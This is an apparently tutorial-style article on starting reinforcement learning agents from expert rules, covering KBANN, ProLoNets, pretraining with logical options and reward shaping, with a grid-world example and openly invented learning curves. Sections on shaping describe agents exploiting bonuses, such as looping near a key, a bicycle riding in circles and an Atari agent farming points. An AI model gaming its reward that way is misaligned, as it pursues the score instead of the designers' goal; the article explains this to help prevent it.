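# Starting Learning Agents from Expert Rules: Effects on Sample Efficiency, Safety and Behaviour under Distribution Shift

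## Learning agents, expert rules and what can be measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take sequences of actions that earn reward. In the simplest version, the agent starts with no knowledge of the task. For many tasks, however, experts already have useful knowledge, and some of it can be written as short rules of the form "if this, then do that". An agent that starts from such rules can skip much of the early trial and error, but it can also inherit the experts' mistakes, or lose their knowledge once it begins to learn on its own. How much the rules help depends on how the agent is given them and on which results are measured.

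### The learning agent

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, judge a policy by its long-run reward, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward sixty steps away counts about 55 per cent as much as an immediate one.

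The running example is the Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup*, a small grid world from the open-source Minigrid family in which the agent must unlock a door and then pick up a box in the room behind it. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick up an object, drop one, or toggle whatever is in front of it. Toggling a locked door opens it if the agent holds the key. The agent can carry only one object at a time and observes only a seven-by-seven patch of tiles. Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so finishing in 60 of 300 permitted steps earns 0.82. Failure earns nothing. The version used here adds lava on some tiles, and stepping into it ends the attempt.

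Most learners estimate a value function, the discounted reward to expect from a state, V(s), or from an action in a state, Q(s, a). Value-based methods such as Q-learning derive the policy from these estimates, while policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Actor-critic methods do both. The actor is the policy, the critic is the value function, and after each step the learner computes an error:

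δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic's value estimates are 0.40 for "holding the key in front of the locked door" and 0.60 for "standing at the open door". Toggling the door earns no immediate reward, so δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.194. Because the error is positive, the update raises the estimate for the earlier state and makes toggling more likely in that state.

None of this works until the agent has found some reward, and for that it must explore, meaning that it must try actions whose value it does not yet know. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with small probability ε. In the grid task, an agent acting at random has to fetch the key, find the door, toggle it and reach the box before it receives any reward. The Farama Foundation notes that sparse reward makes *Door Key*, a similar task in which the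 goal is a green square, difficult for classical algorithms. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) trained a standard actor-critic method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for 120,000 interactions on each of several such grids. The area under the learning curve was 0.37 on a five-by-five grid and 0.01 on a six-by-six grid. Learning in this way, from random initial weights and with no task knowledge supplied, is called tabula rasa learning, and it is the baseline against which any use of rules must be judged.

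### Expert rules

Expert rules are explicit if-then instructions, or hand-written formulas for acting, that someone has written before learning begins. For the grid task an expert might write these:

- If the door is locked and the agent does not hold the key, go to the key and pick it up.
- If the door is locked and the agent holds the key, go to the door and toggle it.
- If the door is open and the agent still holds the key, drop the key.
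- If the door is open and the agent's hands are empty, go to the box and pick it up.
- If the tile ahead is lava, do not step forward.

With a path-finding routine behind "go to" and a default action, such as "turn left", for when the object is out of view, the list becomes a rule policy, which is a complete policy that a computer can execute. The policy is decent but fragile, because an expert could easily forget the line about dropping the key. The agent would then stand in front of the box, still holding the key, until time ran out.

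The line about lava forbids an action without recommending another. Najar and Chetouani likewise distinguish general constraints from general instructions. They class both as "general advice", which a teacher can give in advance because it does not depend on the learner's current situation. A person who watches the agent and calls out "not that way" is giving contextual advice, which requires the person to be present while the agent acts.

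On their account, demonstrations differ from advice in that the teacher has to perform the task. A recording of someone fetching the key covers one route through one layout, and the learner must work out for itself that the task required the key but not the detour. Anybody with a rule policy can easily run it and record demonstrations, but recovering the rules from recordings is a research problem. A simulator supplies another kind of knowledge. It reproduces what happens when the agent toggles the door, but contains no recommendation about whether to do so.

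Pretrained models are the hardest to distinguish from rules. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) lists samples, policies, models and value functions among the things a learner can carry over from an earlier task. This knowledge comes from training, and in a neural network it is stored in weights that nobody can read as conditions and actions. A language model's output counts as expert rules if the model writes out the five lines above, even if its expertise is in doubt, but not if it picks the agent's moves directly.

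### Where the idea comes from

The idea of telling a program what to do instead of training it is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker" at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and published the proposal in 1959 as *Programs with Common Sense*. He wrote that the program's behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it". He contrasted it with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which tuned numerical weights from experience but could not discover an abstract principle of play. In McCarthy's example, the program would plan a trip to the airport. From premises such as "I am at my desk" and "the car is at home", and rules about when one can walk or drive, it would deduce that it should walk to the car and then drive. He held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it, and he left learning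 from experience for a later stage.

In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to one of the premises. McCarthy had made "at" transitive, so that if the desk is at home and I am at the desk, I am at home. But if "at" means something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", a long enough chain would put everything next to everything else. This was a toy example, but expert rules often fail in the same way, because they hold in every case their author had in mind but not in one the author hadn't considered.

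Expert systems put rules to practical use, above all in the 1980s. The best-known early example is Mycin, a program for medical diagnosis. These systems stored specialists' knowledge as rules, which a separate inference engine applied. McCarthy conceded in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that their performance within their own domains was often very impressive, but he called them "brittle" because they were difficult to extend beyond their original scope. Najar and Chetouani trace the first working advice taker to a 1981 card-playing agent by Hayes-Roth and colleagues, who wrote its concepts, rules and heuristics as expressions in the programming language LISP. The last of the five steps in the general scheme behind it was to judge the value of the advice. Reinforcement learning offers a natural way to do this, because reward gives the learner evidence about the rules that does not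 come from the person who wrote them.

### Four ways in

Designers can use rules to set the network's starting weights, so that it roughly follows them from the start. They can either translate the rules into weights, as in knowledge-based neural networks, or use behaviour cloning, which trains the network to reproduce the rule policy's actions. Rules can also change rewards or initial value estimates, for example by adding a bonus for picking up the key or raising the initial estimate for toggling the door. They can guide exploration by having the rule policy choose some of the actions during training, so that the learner meets open doors long before it could open one unaided. Rules can also stay in force as limits on the agent's actions, for instance through an action mask, a function m(s, a) that equals 0 for every forbidden action and 1 for every permitted one.

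Other papers classify the methods differently. Najar and Chetouani sort them by the stage that the advice affects: the reward function, the value function, the policy or the individual decision. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024) lists imitation, residual policies, reward shaping and the initialisation of Q-values, but has no separate category for standing limits on actions, which deserve one. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A learner can accept a penalty in return for other gains, whereas a separate layer that checks each action can block those that break a limit. According to *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), most earlier work used masks only to remove invalid moves. That paper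 extends them to heuristic rules of the kind an expert would write.

The way an agent receives knowledge makes a large difference, even when the knowledge is identical. Syed gave a PPO agent the same facts about keys and doors on the five-by-five grid as extra input features, as shaping rewards or as a mask. Across thirty random seeds, the areas under the curve were 0.43, 0.65 and 0.69, against 0.39 with no help. In a separate set of runs, he falsified the critical facts. The shaped agent did about as well as an unaided one, while the masked agent scored exactly zero, because the corrupted mask blocked about 82 per cent of the chances to pick up the key or open the door. These grids are tiny, so the sizes of the effects may well not carry over to larger tasks, but the cause of the failure should, because an agent cannot learn to complete a task if the mask blocks an action the task requires.

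### What counts as gain or loss

Let J(t) be the agent's success rate after t interactions with its environment, where an interaction is one action and its result. Much of the vocabulary for comparing curves of J(t) comes from transfer learning, the study of how experience on one task helps with another, and in particular from *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009).

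Performance at the start is J(0). Taylor and Stone call an improvement in it the "jumpstart", and point out that it does not measure learning. The usual measure of sample efficiency is the number of interactions needed to reach a target τ, which is the smallest t for which J(t) ≥ τ. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose τ. Final performance is the level a learner reaches when more training no longer helps, although on hard tasks it can be difficult to tell when that has happened.

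A warm start is any start from a policy, value function or data set that already contains task knowledge. An agent with a warm start can lose performance early in training, so evaluations should also measure the depth of this drop, which is J(0) minus the lowest J(t) that follows. An agent that learns from scratch has almost nothing to lose in this way. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language-model agent that first imitated a reference policy with a 65 per cent success rate and then trained by reinforcement learning. The agent unlearned some of its good behaviour because the learned model that scored its intermediate steps was noisy.

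*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) measures safety with a cost signal separate from the reward, and requires the expected discounted cost to stay below a threshold d while the agent maximises its return. In the grid task, each step into lava has a cost of 1. A threshold on expected cost still permits a few unsafe actions, and Yang and colleagues note that a well-known algorithm of this type finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then. Summing violations over the whole of training is therefore a stricter test than inspecting the finished policy, and it is the right test whenever the agent learns in the real world.

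Performance after a shift is the success rate, without further training, in conditions that differ from those of training. The Farama Foundation's *Blocked Unlock Pickup* offers a ready-made case, with a ball in front of the door. An agent that follows the five rules fetches the key, walks towards the door and gets stuck, because its author never thought of balls. (Shifts come in several kinds, and an obstacle is only one.)

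The following learning curves are invented. One agent starts from the rules, the other from nothing.

| Interactions | Warm start: success | Tabula rasa: success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 200,000 | 45% | 5% |
| 400,000 | 60% | 20% |
| 600,000 | 75% | 50% |
| 800,000 | 80% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 90% |
| 2,000,000 | 82% | 95% |

With equally invented figures for lava and for the blocked door, the comparison comes out like this:

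| Measure | Warm start | Tabula rasa | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the start | 70% | 0% | Warm start |
| Interactions to reach 75% | 600,000 | 800,000 | Warm start |
| Interactions to reach 90% | never | 1,000,000 | Tabula rasa |
| Depth of early drop | 25 points | none | Tabula rasa |
| Steps into lava, summed | 600 | 4,100 | Warm start |
| Final performance | 82% | 95% | Tabula rasa |
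| Success with the door blocked | 30% | 15% | Warm start |

Raising the target from 75 to 90 per cent reverses which agent counts as more sample-efficient. With a target of 65 per cent, the warm-started agent would meet it before any interactions, then spend most of the next 470,000 below it. Comparing only the two learners also leaves out the rule policy itself, which would have stayed at 70 per cent throughout. The warm-started agent was therefore worse than the rules it began with for roughly its first half-million interactions.

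A single summary number is not enough to compare the two agents. Over the first two million interactions, the warm-started agent has the higher average success, about 75 per cent to 66. If both agents continue at their final levels to four million, the tabula rasa learner leads by about 81 to 78. Taylor and Stone point out that, given enough time, a slow learner with a slightly higher plateau always overtakes a faster one in total reward. They also show that a ratio, the extra area under one curve divided by the area under the other, depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Areas of 1,000 and 500 give a ratio of 1.0. Adding a constant bonus worth 500 to each agent lowers the ratio to 0.5, although neither agent behaves any differently.

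Such disagreements also occur in real experiments. In Syed's thirty-seed comparison, masking had the larger area under the curve, but shaping solved the task in 29 runs and masking in 26, a difference that could be due to chance. His results with a simpler, table-based Q-learner are clearer. With a weak shaping reward, the Q-learner's area under the curve was 0.32, about the same as the unaided learner's 0.30, but its solve rate was 0.00, compared with 0.53 for the unaided learner. Judged by area alone, the shaping would have seemed harmless. On the hardest grids, runs tend either to solve the task or to fail outright, so an average over seeds may not describe any individual run.

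All of these measures cover only the period after the learner starts. Taylor and Stone ask whether the effort of acquiring prior knowledge should be counted or disregarded as already spent, and report that most of the methods they surveyed ignored the time spent training on the earlier task. For expert rules, this effort is mainly an expert's working hours, which cannot be converted into a number of interactions. But if the expert tuned the rules by running them in the environment, those trial runs were also interactions, and they are missing from a curve that begins at 70 per cent.

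## Writing rules into the starting weights of a network

Rules can set a network's starting weights in two ways. Direct translation turns each condition and action into specific units and connections, and needs no data. Behaviour cloning trains an ordinary network on recordings of the rule policy.

The two methods produce different networks, even if both act alike at first. In a translated network, a reader can identify the unit that represents "the agent holds the key", at least until training begins to change it. The translated network also applies the rules to combinations of conditions that never came up in practice. In the grid task, for example, the rules drop the key once the door is open, so recordings of them never show an agent standing at the box with the key in its hand. The translated network would still drop the key there, because that rule applies wherever the agent stands.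 A cloned network has not been trained on this case, so its response may not follow the rule. However, cloning works for any policy a computer can run, including the path-finding routine behind "go to the key", which is easy to record but hard to express as a few weights.

### Turning logic into weights

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, described KBANN, the classic method for translating rules into network weights. They built it for classification, but later work applied it to reinforcement learning. Each unit in a KBANN network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, subtracts a bias, and passes the total z through the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The output is close to 1 when z is well above zero and close to 0 when z is well below it.

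To translate a rule that joins its conditions with "and", KBANN gives a weight of ω to every condition that must be true and −ω to every one that must be false. It sets the bias to (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well. For the rule "if the door is open, the box is ahead and the agent is not holding the key, pick up the box", P is 2, so with ω = 4 the bias is 6.

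| Door open | Box ahead | Holding key | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| yes | yes | yes | 4 + 4 − 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| no | yes | no | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |

For conditions joined by "or", every weight is again ω but the bias is only ω/2, so a single true condition brings the total to 2. Two rules can also lead to the same conclusion. For example, conditions 1, 2 and 3 together might justify it, and so might conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven fed one unit, no bias would make the unit activate for either group but not for a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7. KBANN therefore builds an "and" unit for each rule and connects these units to an "or" unit.

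The network reproduces the rules only approximately. A satisfied rule outputs 0.88 instead of 1, so a second-level rule that requires two such conclusions outputs only 0.74, and one that requires five outputs 0.40, even though all its conditions hold. A larger ω would fix this, but it would also push outputs closer to 0 and 1, where they are harder to correct through training.

KBANN then prepares the network to learn what the rules leave out. It adds inputs for features that the rules omit but an expert considers relevant, connects neighbouring layers with links of weight zero, and shifts every weight by a tiny random amount. In the grid task, an input for "ball ahead" would have almost no effect at first, but training could give it one. An expert would still have to anticipate that balls might matter and include the input before training. Experts can also mark a rule as "definitional",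 in which case training does not change its weights.

Refinement uses backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from each error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Networks built from rules start with confident answers, some of them wrong, and training with the usual squared error corrects confident mistakes slowly. The correction to an output a whose correct value is d is proportional to (a − d) × a(1 − a). If a = 0.99 and d = 0, this is about 0.01, so the output barely changes. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, an error measure that cancels the factor a(1 − a) and leaves a correction proportional to a − d, which is 0.99 in this example.

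### What imperfect rules were worth

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems in molecular biology. In one, the network had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, from sequences 57 letters long. A colleague had taken the rules from the biological literature, and they were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters in a data set of 106 sequences. The rules still made good starting weights. KBANN networks needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate they reached with 80, while ordinary networks needed more than 50 to come close to their own best.

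The other problem was to find splice junctions, the points at which a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a gene. The rules classified 61 per cent of the examples correctly. KBANN again needed only about a third as many examples as an ordinary network, but with the largest training set its error rate was about two points higher. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the rules may have kept the network from reaching a very different solution. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, had already proposed treating the initial knowledge as "worth" some number of training examples. On that view, rules matter most where examples are scarce or expensive.

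Towell and Shavlik concluded that this advantage probably came from the combination of the network's layout and its weights. When they kept the layout derived from the promoter rules but replaced the weights with random ones, the network learned more slowly and made more errors than KBANN, and it did no better than an ordinary network. They also tried ordinary networks connected mainly to the inputs that appear in the rules. The best of these did better than a fully connected network but worse than KBANN.

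The experimenters also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. KBANN still beat an ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two in the original rules. Reversing conditions, so that "must be true" became "must be false", did far more harm, and by the time 30 per cent were reversed, the rules were worse than none. Shavlik reports that deleting conditions removed the advantage after about 25 per cent were gone. Training can lower the weight of an irrelevant condition fairly easily, but it has to find a missing one among all the inputs.

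Opitz and Shavlik (1993), in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that when whole rules are missing, training can corrupt the original rules, "even those that were initially correct". KBANN creates units for the rules it receives, and unless someone requests spare units, the network can represent a missing rule only by changing an existing one. For example, if the expert forgets the rule about dropping the key, the network has no unit for "door open and key in hand", so training may instead alter the units for fetching the key or approaching the box, which were already correct.

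Opitz and Shavlik's remedy, TopGen, adds units during training. As *Data-Driven Theory Refinement Algorithms* describes it, TopGen keeps a queue of candidate networks, ranked by their accuracy on examples held back from training. It takes the best one, makes several new networks from it by adding units in different places, trains them and returns them to the queue. The later paper *Dynamically adding symbolically meaningful nodes to knowledge-based neural networks* reports that this worked on four real-world problems and an artificial chess domain, and that it matters where the new units go, because extra capacity in the wrong place does not protect the rules.

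These experiments all involved classification, where the training data include the right answer for every example. A reinforcement learner has only rewards, which may arrive many steps after the actions that earned them. It also learns from the states its own policy reaches, so a bad rule can keep it from reaching the states that would show the rule is wrong.

### Advice to an agent that is already learning

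*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) applied KBANN's translation to reinforcement learning. The agent was a Q-learner whose value function was a neural network, and it could accept advice at any point in training. An earlier version, *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, describes an observer who watches the agent and occasionally makes suggestions in a simple programming language. The system translates each suggestion into new units in the value network, then refines the whole network with ordinary Q-learning.

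Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) reproduce some of the advice, which is for a video game. One piece of advice is to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. Another, for a surrounded agent, is to push east and step east repeatedly until a stopping condition holds. KBANN's original rules could not express such advice, because they allow no loops and a two-step instruction requires some memory of having taken the first step. Maclin and Shavlik therefore had to extend the translation.

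Good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward at whatever stage of training the observer gave it, and additional advice later on produced further gains. This makes the method more flexible than a warm start, since the observer can see where the agent goes wrong before writing a rule. It also makes the human effort harder to measure, because the observer has to keep watching.

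The advice here becomes part of the value function, so it affects behaviour only indirectly. The agent follows a suggestion because it now estimates a higher value for that action than for the others. If the action keeps leading to poor results, learning lowers the estimate and the agent stops choosing it.

### ProLoNets

A more recent method writes the rules into the policy itself. Silva and Gombolay (2021), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, start from a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no checks that branch until they arrive at an action. They turn the tree into a network called a ProLoNet, short for propositional logic net. Each check becomes a decision node with the output

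D = σ[α(w·x − c)]

Here x is the list of input features, and w holds one weight per feature. For a check on a single feature, w has a 1 in that feature's position and 0 everywhere else. The threshold is c. D is the degree to which the check counts as true, and 1 − D is the degree to which it counts as false. The parameter α controls how sharply the check separates true from false. At α = 0, D is 0.5 for every check, while a large α makes the tree behave almost like ordinary if-then code.

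Each branch ends in a leaf that holds one weight per action, initially 1 for the action that the expert chose and 0 for the rest. To compute its output, the network multiplies together the D and 1 − D values along the path to each leaf, multiplies the leaf's weights by that product, and adds up the results for each action across all the leaves. Training can change w, c, α and the leaf weights, so it can move a threshold, bring another feature into a check or replace an action.

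Silva and Gombolay's worked example uses cart pole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The rule is "if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right". The cart's position is the first of four features and the centre is at 0, so w = [1, 0, 0, 0] and c = 0. With α = 1 and the state x = [2, 1, 0, 3], the node gives σ(2) = 0.88. The leaf for "left" is [1, 0] and the leaf for "right" is [0, 1], so the output is 0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1] = [0.88, 0.12].

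According to the example, the agent now moves left with probability 0.88. But the paper states that the network passes its output through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. A softmax of [0.88, 0.12] would give "left" a probability of about 0.68. The 0.88 is consistent with the pseudocode in the appendix, which has no softmax. The difference is small for two actions but would be very large for many. With 44 actions, the number in Silva and Gombolay's largest experiment, a softmax over a perfectly confident output of one 1 and forty-three 0s would give the expert's action a probability of only 6 per cent, so the network could hardly be said to follow its rules.

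Even without a softmax, the network may follow the rules only loosely. In the grid task, the checks "the door is locked" and "the agent holds the key" are each a feature equal to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. When the sigmoid's steepness α is 1, Silva and Gombolay's starting value, each true check gives σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the leaf for "toggle" receives 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.39. At α = 10 it would receive 0.99. Silva and Gombolay regard some looseness as useful because it makes the agent explore, but anyone who wants the rules obeyed from the first step should check the scale of the features before relying on the translated rules.

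A tree with a few checks also has few parameters, the same shortage that TopGen addressed. Silva and Gombolay address it with dynamic growth. The agent acts with the expert's tree but also trains a deeper copy, in which a new random check with two new leaves replaces each original leaf. After each episode, the agent compares the entropy of each original leaf, a measure of how evenly the leaf spreads probability across actions, with the combined entropy of its two replacements. If the original leaf's entropy is higher by more than a set margin, the agent adopts the replacements.

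In the paper's example, a leaf has settled at [0.5, 0.5], so it favours neither action, while the two leaves that would replace it in the deeper copy have learned [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9]. The original leaf has an entropy of 0.69, and the replacements have 0.33 each, or 0.65 together. The replacements' total is lower by only 0.04, which is less than the margin of 0.1 used in the experiments, so the network would not grow. Growth therefore requires each new leaf to favour one action very strongly.

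### ProLoNets in StarCraft and elsewhere

Silva and Gombolay tested their method on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight. They simplified the game to 193 input features and 44 high-level actions, such as "build pylon", and wrote a decision tree with 10 checks and 11 leaves. The agent played against the game's built-in computer players.

| Opponent | ProLoNet before training | ProLoNet after training | All other agents |
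|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

Two of the losing agents had access to the same rules. One, LOKI, imitated them for its first thousand episodes and then switched to reinforcement learning. The other, DJINN, took its structure from the tree but had to learn the contents of the checks from scratch, much like Towell and Shavlik's network with the right layout and random weights. Neither won a game in 5,000 episodes. An agent that never wins has very little to learn from, so even a starting win rate of one in ten can determine whether it improves at all.

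In the comparison, "all others" includes, by the paper's own definition, the hand-written rules run directly as a policy. If so, the rules won no games, while the loose network made from them won more than a tenth of its games, and the paper does not explain why. Silva and Gombolay also checked how each update changed the agent's chance of winning and undid those that lowered it. This precaution is reasonable, but it takes extra games and can only help an agent that already wins sometimes. The table therefore does not show that the starting rules would have survived ordinary training, in which a warm-started agent can collapse. Silva and Gombolay observed that initial networks with too many parameters often "seemed to degrade quickly".

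They also tested the effect of wrong rules by reversing the sign of a random share of the weights, thresholds and leaf values before training. The tasks were cart pole, lunar lander (landing a small craft gently) and a StarCraft mini-game about hunting enemies called zerglings. The figures are average cumulative rewards, in thousands.

| Starting network | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
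| Expert rules | 449 | 86 | 8.9 |
| Expert rules, no growth | 415 | 49 | 8.8 |
| 5% corrupted | 426 | 50 | 5.1 |
| 10% corrupted | 369 | 45 | 5.9 |
| 15% corrupted | 424 | 45 | 4.1 |
| Random weights | 401 | 55 | −1.3 |

In cart pole the rules hardly matter, because the task is easy to learn without them. In the zergling game, corrupting the rules reduced the reward by a third to a half, but even the worst version did far better than random weights. In lunar lander, however, corrupting 5 per cent of the rules brought the agent down to the level of random weights, although the results varied so much between runs that the drop could partly be noise. Silva and Gombolay call the method robust to imperfect rules in both cart pole and lunar lander, which seems fair for cart pole but too generous for lunar lander.

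A final experiment tested whether people without special training could supply the rules. Fifteen participants, mostly computer science students, each spent about 45 minutes on a simulation in which two drones track two wildfires. They built a decision tree from ready-made checks, such as "if Fire 1 is to my west", and ready-made actions. The score was the negative of the distance between drones and fires, so numbers closer to zero are better. The participants' rules had a median score of −23 before training and −7.9 after it, compared with −87 and −52 for random weights. The rules therefore scored better before training than the randomly initialized network did after it.

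One participant, describing the finished strategy aloud, mistakenly had the drone move east when the fire was to the west. The participants also had a lot of help from the ready-made checks, which settled in advance which features mattered. That is often the hardest part of writing rules.

### Pretraining with logical options

Behaviour cloning and its relatives avoid the translation step, and recent work has extended them. In *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) use rules to choose between options, which are small policies for subtasks such as climbing a ladder. There are three rules for the Atari game *Donkey Kong*: climb if nothing is around, use the hammer if there is one on this level, and jump if a barrel is close. The researchers train each option beforehand in a modified version of the game, with its own reward.

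During pretraining, a logic program picks options according to the rules while a neural network learns alongside it. A gate mixes the two, so that the probability of an action is

π(a) = β × π_logic(a) + (1 − β) × π_network(a)

where β, between 0 and 1, depends on the situation. Because the rules steer the agent through the game, the network gains experience that it would rarely find alone. Ye and colleagues then remove the logic program and the options, and train the network further in the ordinary way.

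In *Donkey Kong*, the logic program scored about 900 by itself, and a standard PPO agent scored about 4,500. The pretrained network reached about 88,000, and further training raised this to 217,000, with a very large spread between runs. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen, but the PPO agent stayed in a corner and punched enemies for points, scoring 14,592 without ever reaching the second floor. The mixture of logic and network reached the second floor in every run and the fourth in half of them. It scored only about 5,000, so the rules would have seemed to hurt performance if judged by points at the end of pretraining. After further training, the network scored 131,842.

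Ye and colleagues also gave a PPO agent the same symbolic information as extra input, without the pretraining, and it never reached *Kangaroo*'s third floor either. This agrees with Syed's finding that facts about keys and doors helped least when they were only added to the agent's observations.

The gains required extra training. The listed budget for training a model is 40 million time steps. If every stage used it in full, the *Donkey Kong* agent trained for 200 million steps across its three options, pretraining and further training, compared with 40 million for the PPO agent. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the pretrained network scored 1,802, below the PPO agent's 3,247, and overtook it only after further training. Ye and colleagues warn that badly designed rules may produce behaviour that is hard to override with later training.

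### Rules about objects, agents that see pixels

Both KBANN and ProLoNets require each of the agent's inputs to have a known meaning. An expert can write "if the agent holds the key" because one input represents holding the key, and the translator can put the rule's weight on that input. An agent that receives only images has no such input. The Atari agents above receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values, and no single value indicates that a barrel is close. Silva and Gombolay left image inputs to future work.

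One solution is to apply the rules to the output of an object detector, but the detector's mistakes then affect the rules. If the detector is right about each object 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a rule that checks three objects receives correct inputs only 86 per cent of the time.

Ye and colleagues use a logic program that reads a list of objects, which a tool called OCAtari extracts from the game, while the network receives only the pixels. The network has to learn which patterns of pixels go with which decisions, and it no longer needs the list after pretraining. This method requires a source of named objects during training, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but much harder on a real robot.

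Imitating the rules also requires the learner's input to contain the information the rules use. Suppose that in the grid task the rule policy reads the whole map from the simulator and turns left or right depending on where the key is. The learner receives only a patch of seven by seven tiles, so when the key lies outside it, the input is the same whether the correct turn is left or right. If the two cases are equally common, a network that imitates the rules will learn to turn left half the time and right half the time, and more recordings will not improve it. The learner needs a way to search for the key, but the rules contain none because the policy that supplied the recordings always had access to the key's location.

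## Turning rules into rewards and value estimates

Designers can leave the network's starting weights random and put the expert's knowledge into the rewards instead. This avoids one of the difficulties with images, because the program that computes the rewards can read the simulator's full map even if the agent sees only pixels. Reward shaping adds a term F to the environment's reward r after each step. The agent learns from r + F, which can be informative long before it first reaches the box.

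### Bonuses that backfire

A simple way to turn the rule "go to the key" into a reward is to give the agent +1 for every step that brings it nearer to the key and deduct nothing for stepping away. An agent can exploit this by walking back and forth. It steps towards the key, turns around, steps away and turns around again. Each about-turn takes two actions, so the loop takes six and earns one point, and the agent collects 50 points in a 300-step attempt. An agent that walks six tiles to the key and then completes the task gets six points in bonuses and less than one for the box, so the best policy under the new reward never picks up the key.

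In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a simple example in which a chain of four places leads to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. A round trip therefore earns 1, and without discounting, enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal.

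### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to deduct as much for moving away as the agent received for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this its general form. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state is, and sets

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be minus the distance to the key, and let γ = 1. A step towards the key now earns +1, a step away earns −1 and a turn earns 0, so the six-action loop earns nothing in total. In Klassen's chain, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a step forward a reward of 2 and a step back a reward of −4. A step forward and back therefore earns −2 in total, the same as without a bonus.

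The same cancellation occurs on any route. Suppose that an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the attempt never ends, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, so a policy within 0.05 of the optimum under the shaped reward is within 0.05 of the optimum under the original reward.

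Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling by a positive factor can make a suboptimal policy optimal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that rewards written by language models are not potential-based, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile for the agent to prolong the attempt. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which route is best.

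The proof does not automatically hold when attempts end, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish then. If Φ is 0.5 whenever the door is open, an agent that opens the door and walks into lava keeps up to half a point, although the task gives no reward for failure. *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) therefore sets the potential to zero in every state where an attempt ends, even when it ends only because time has run out.

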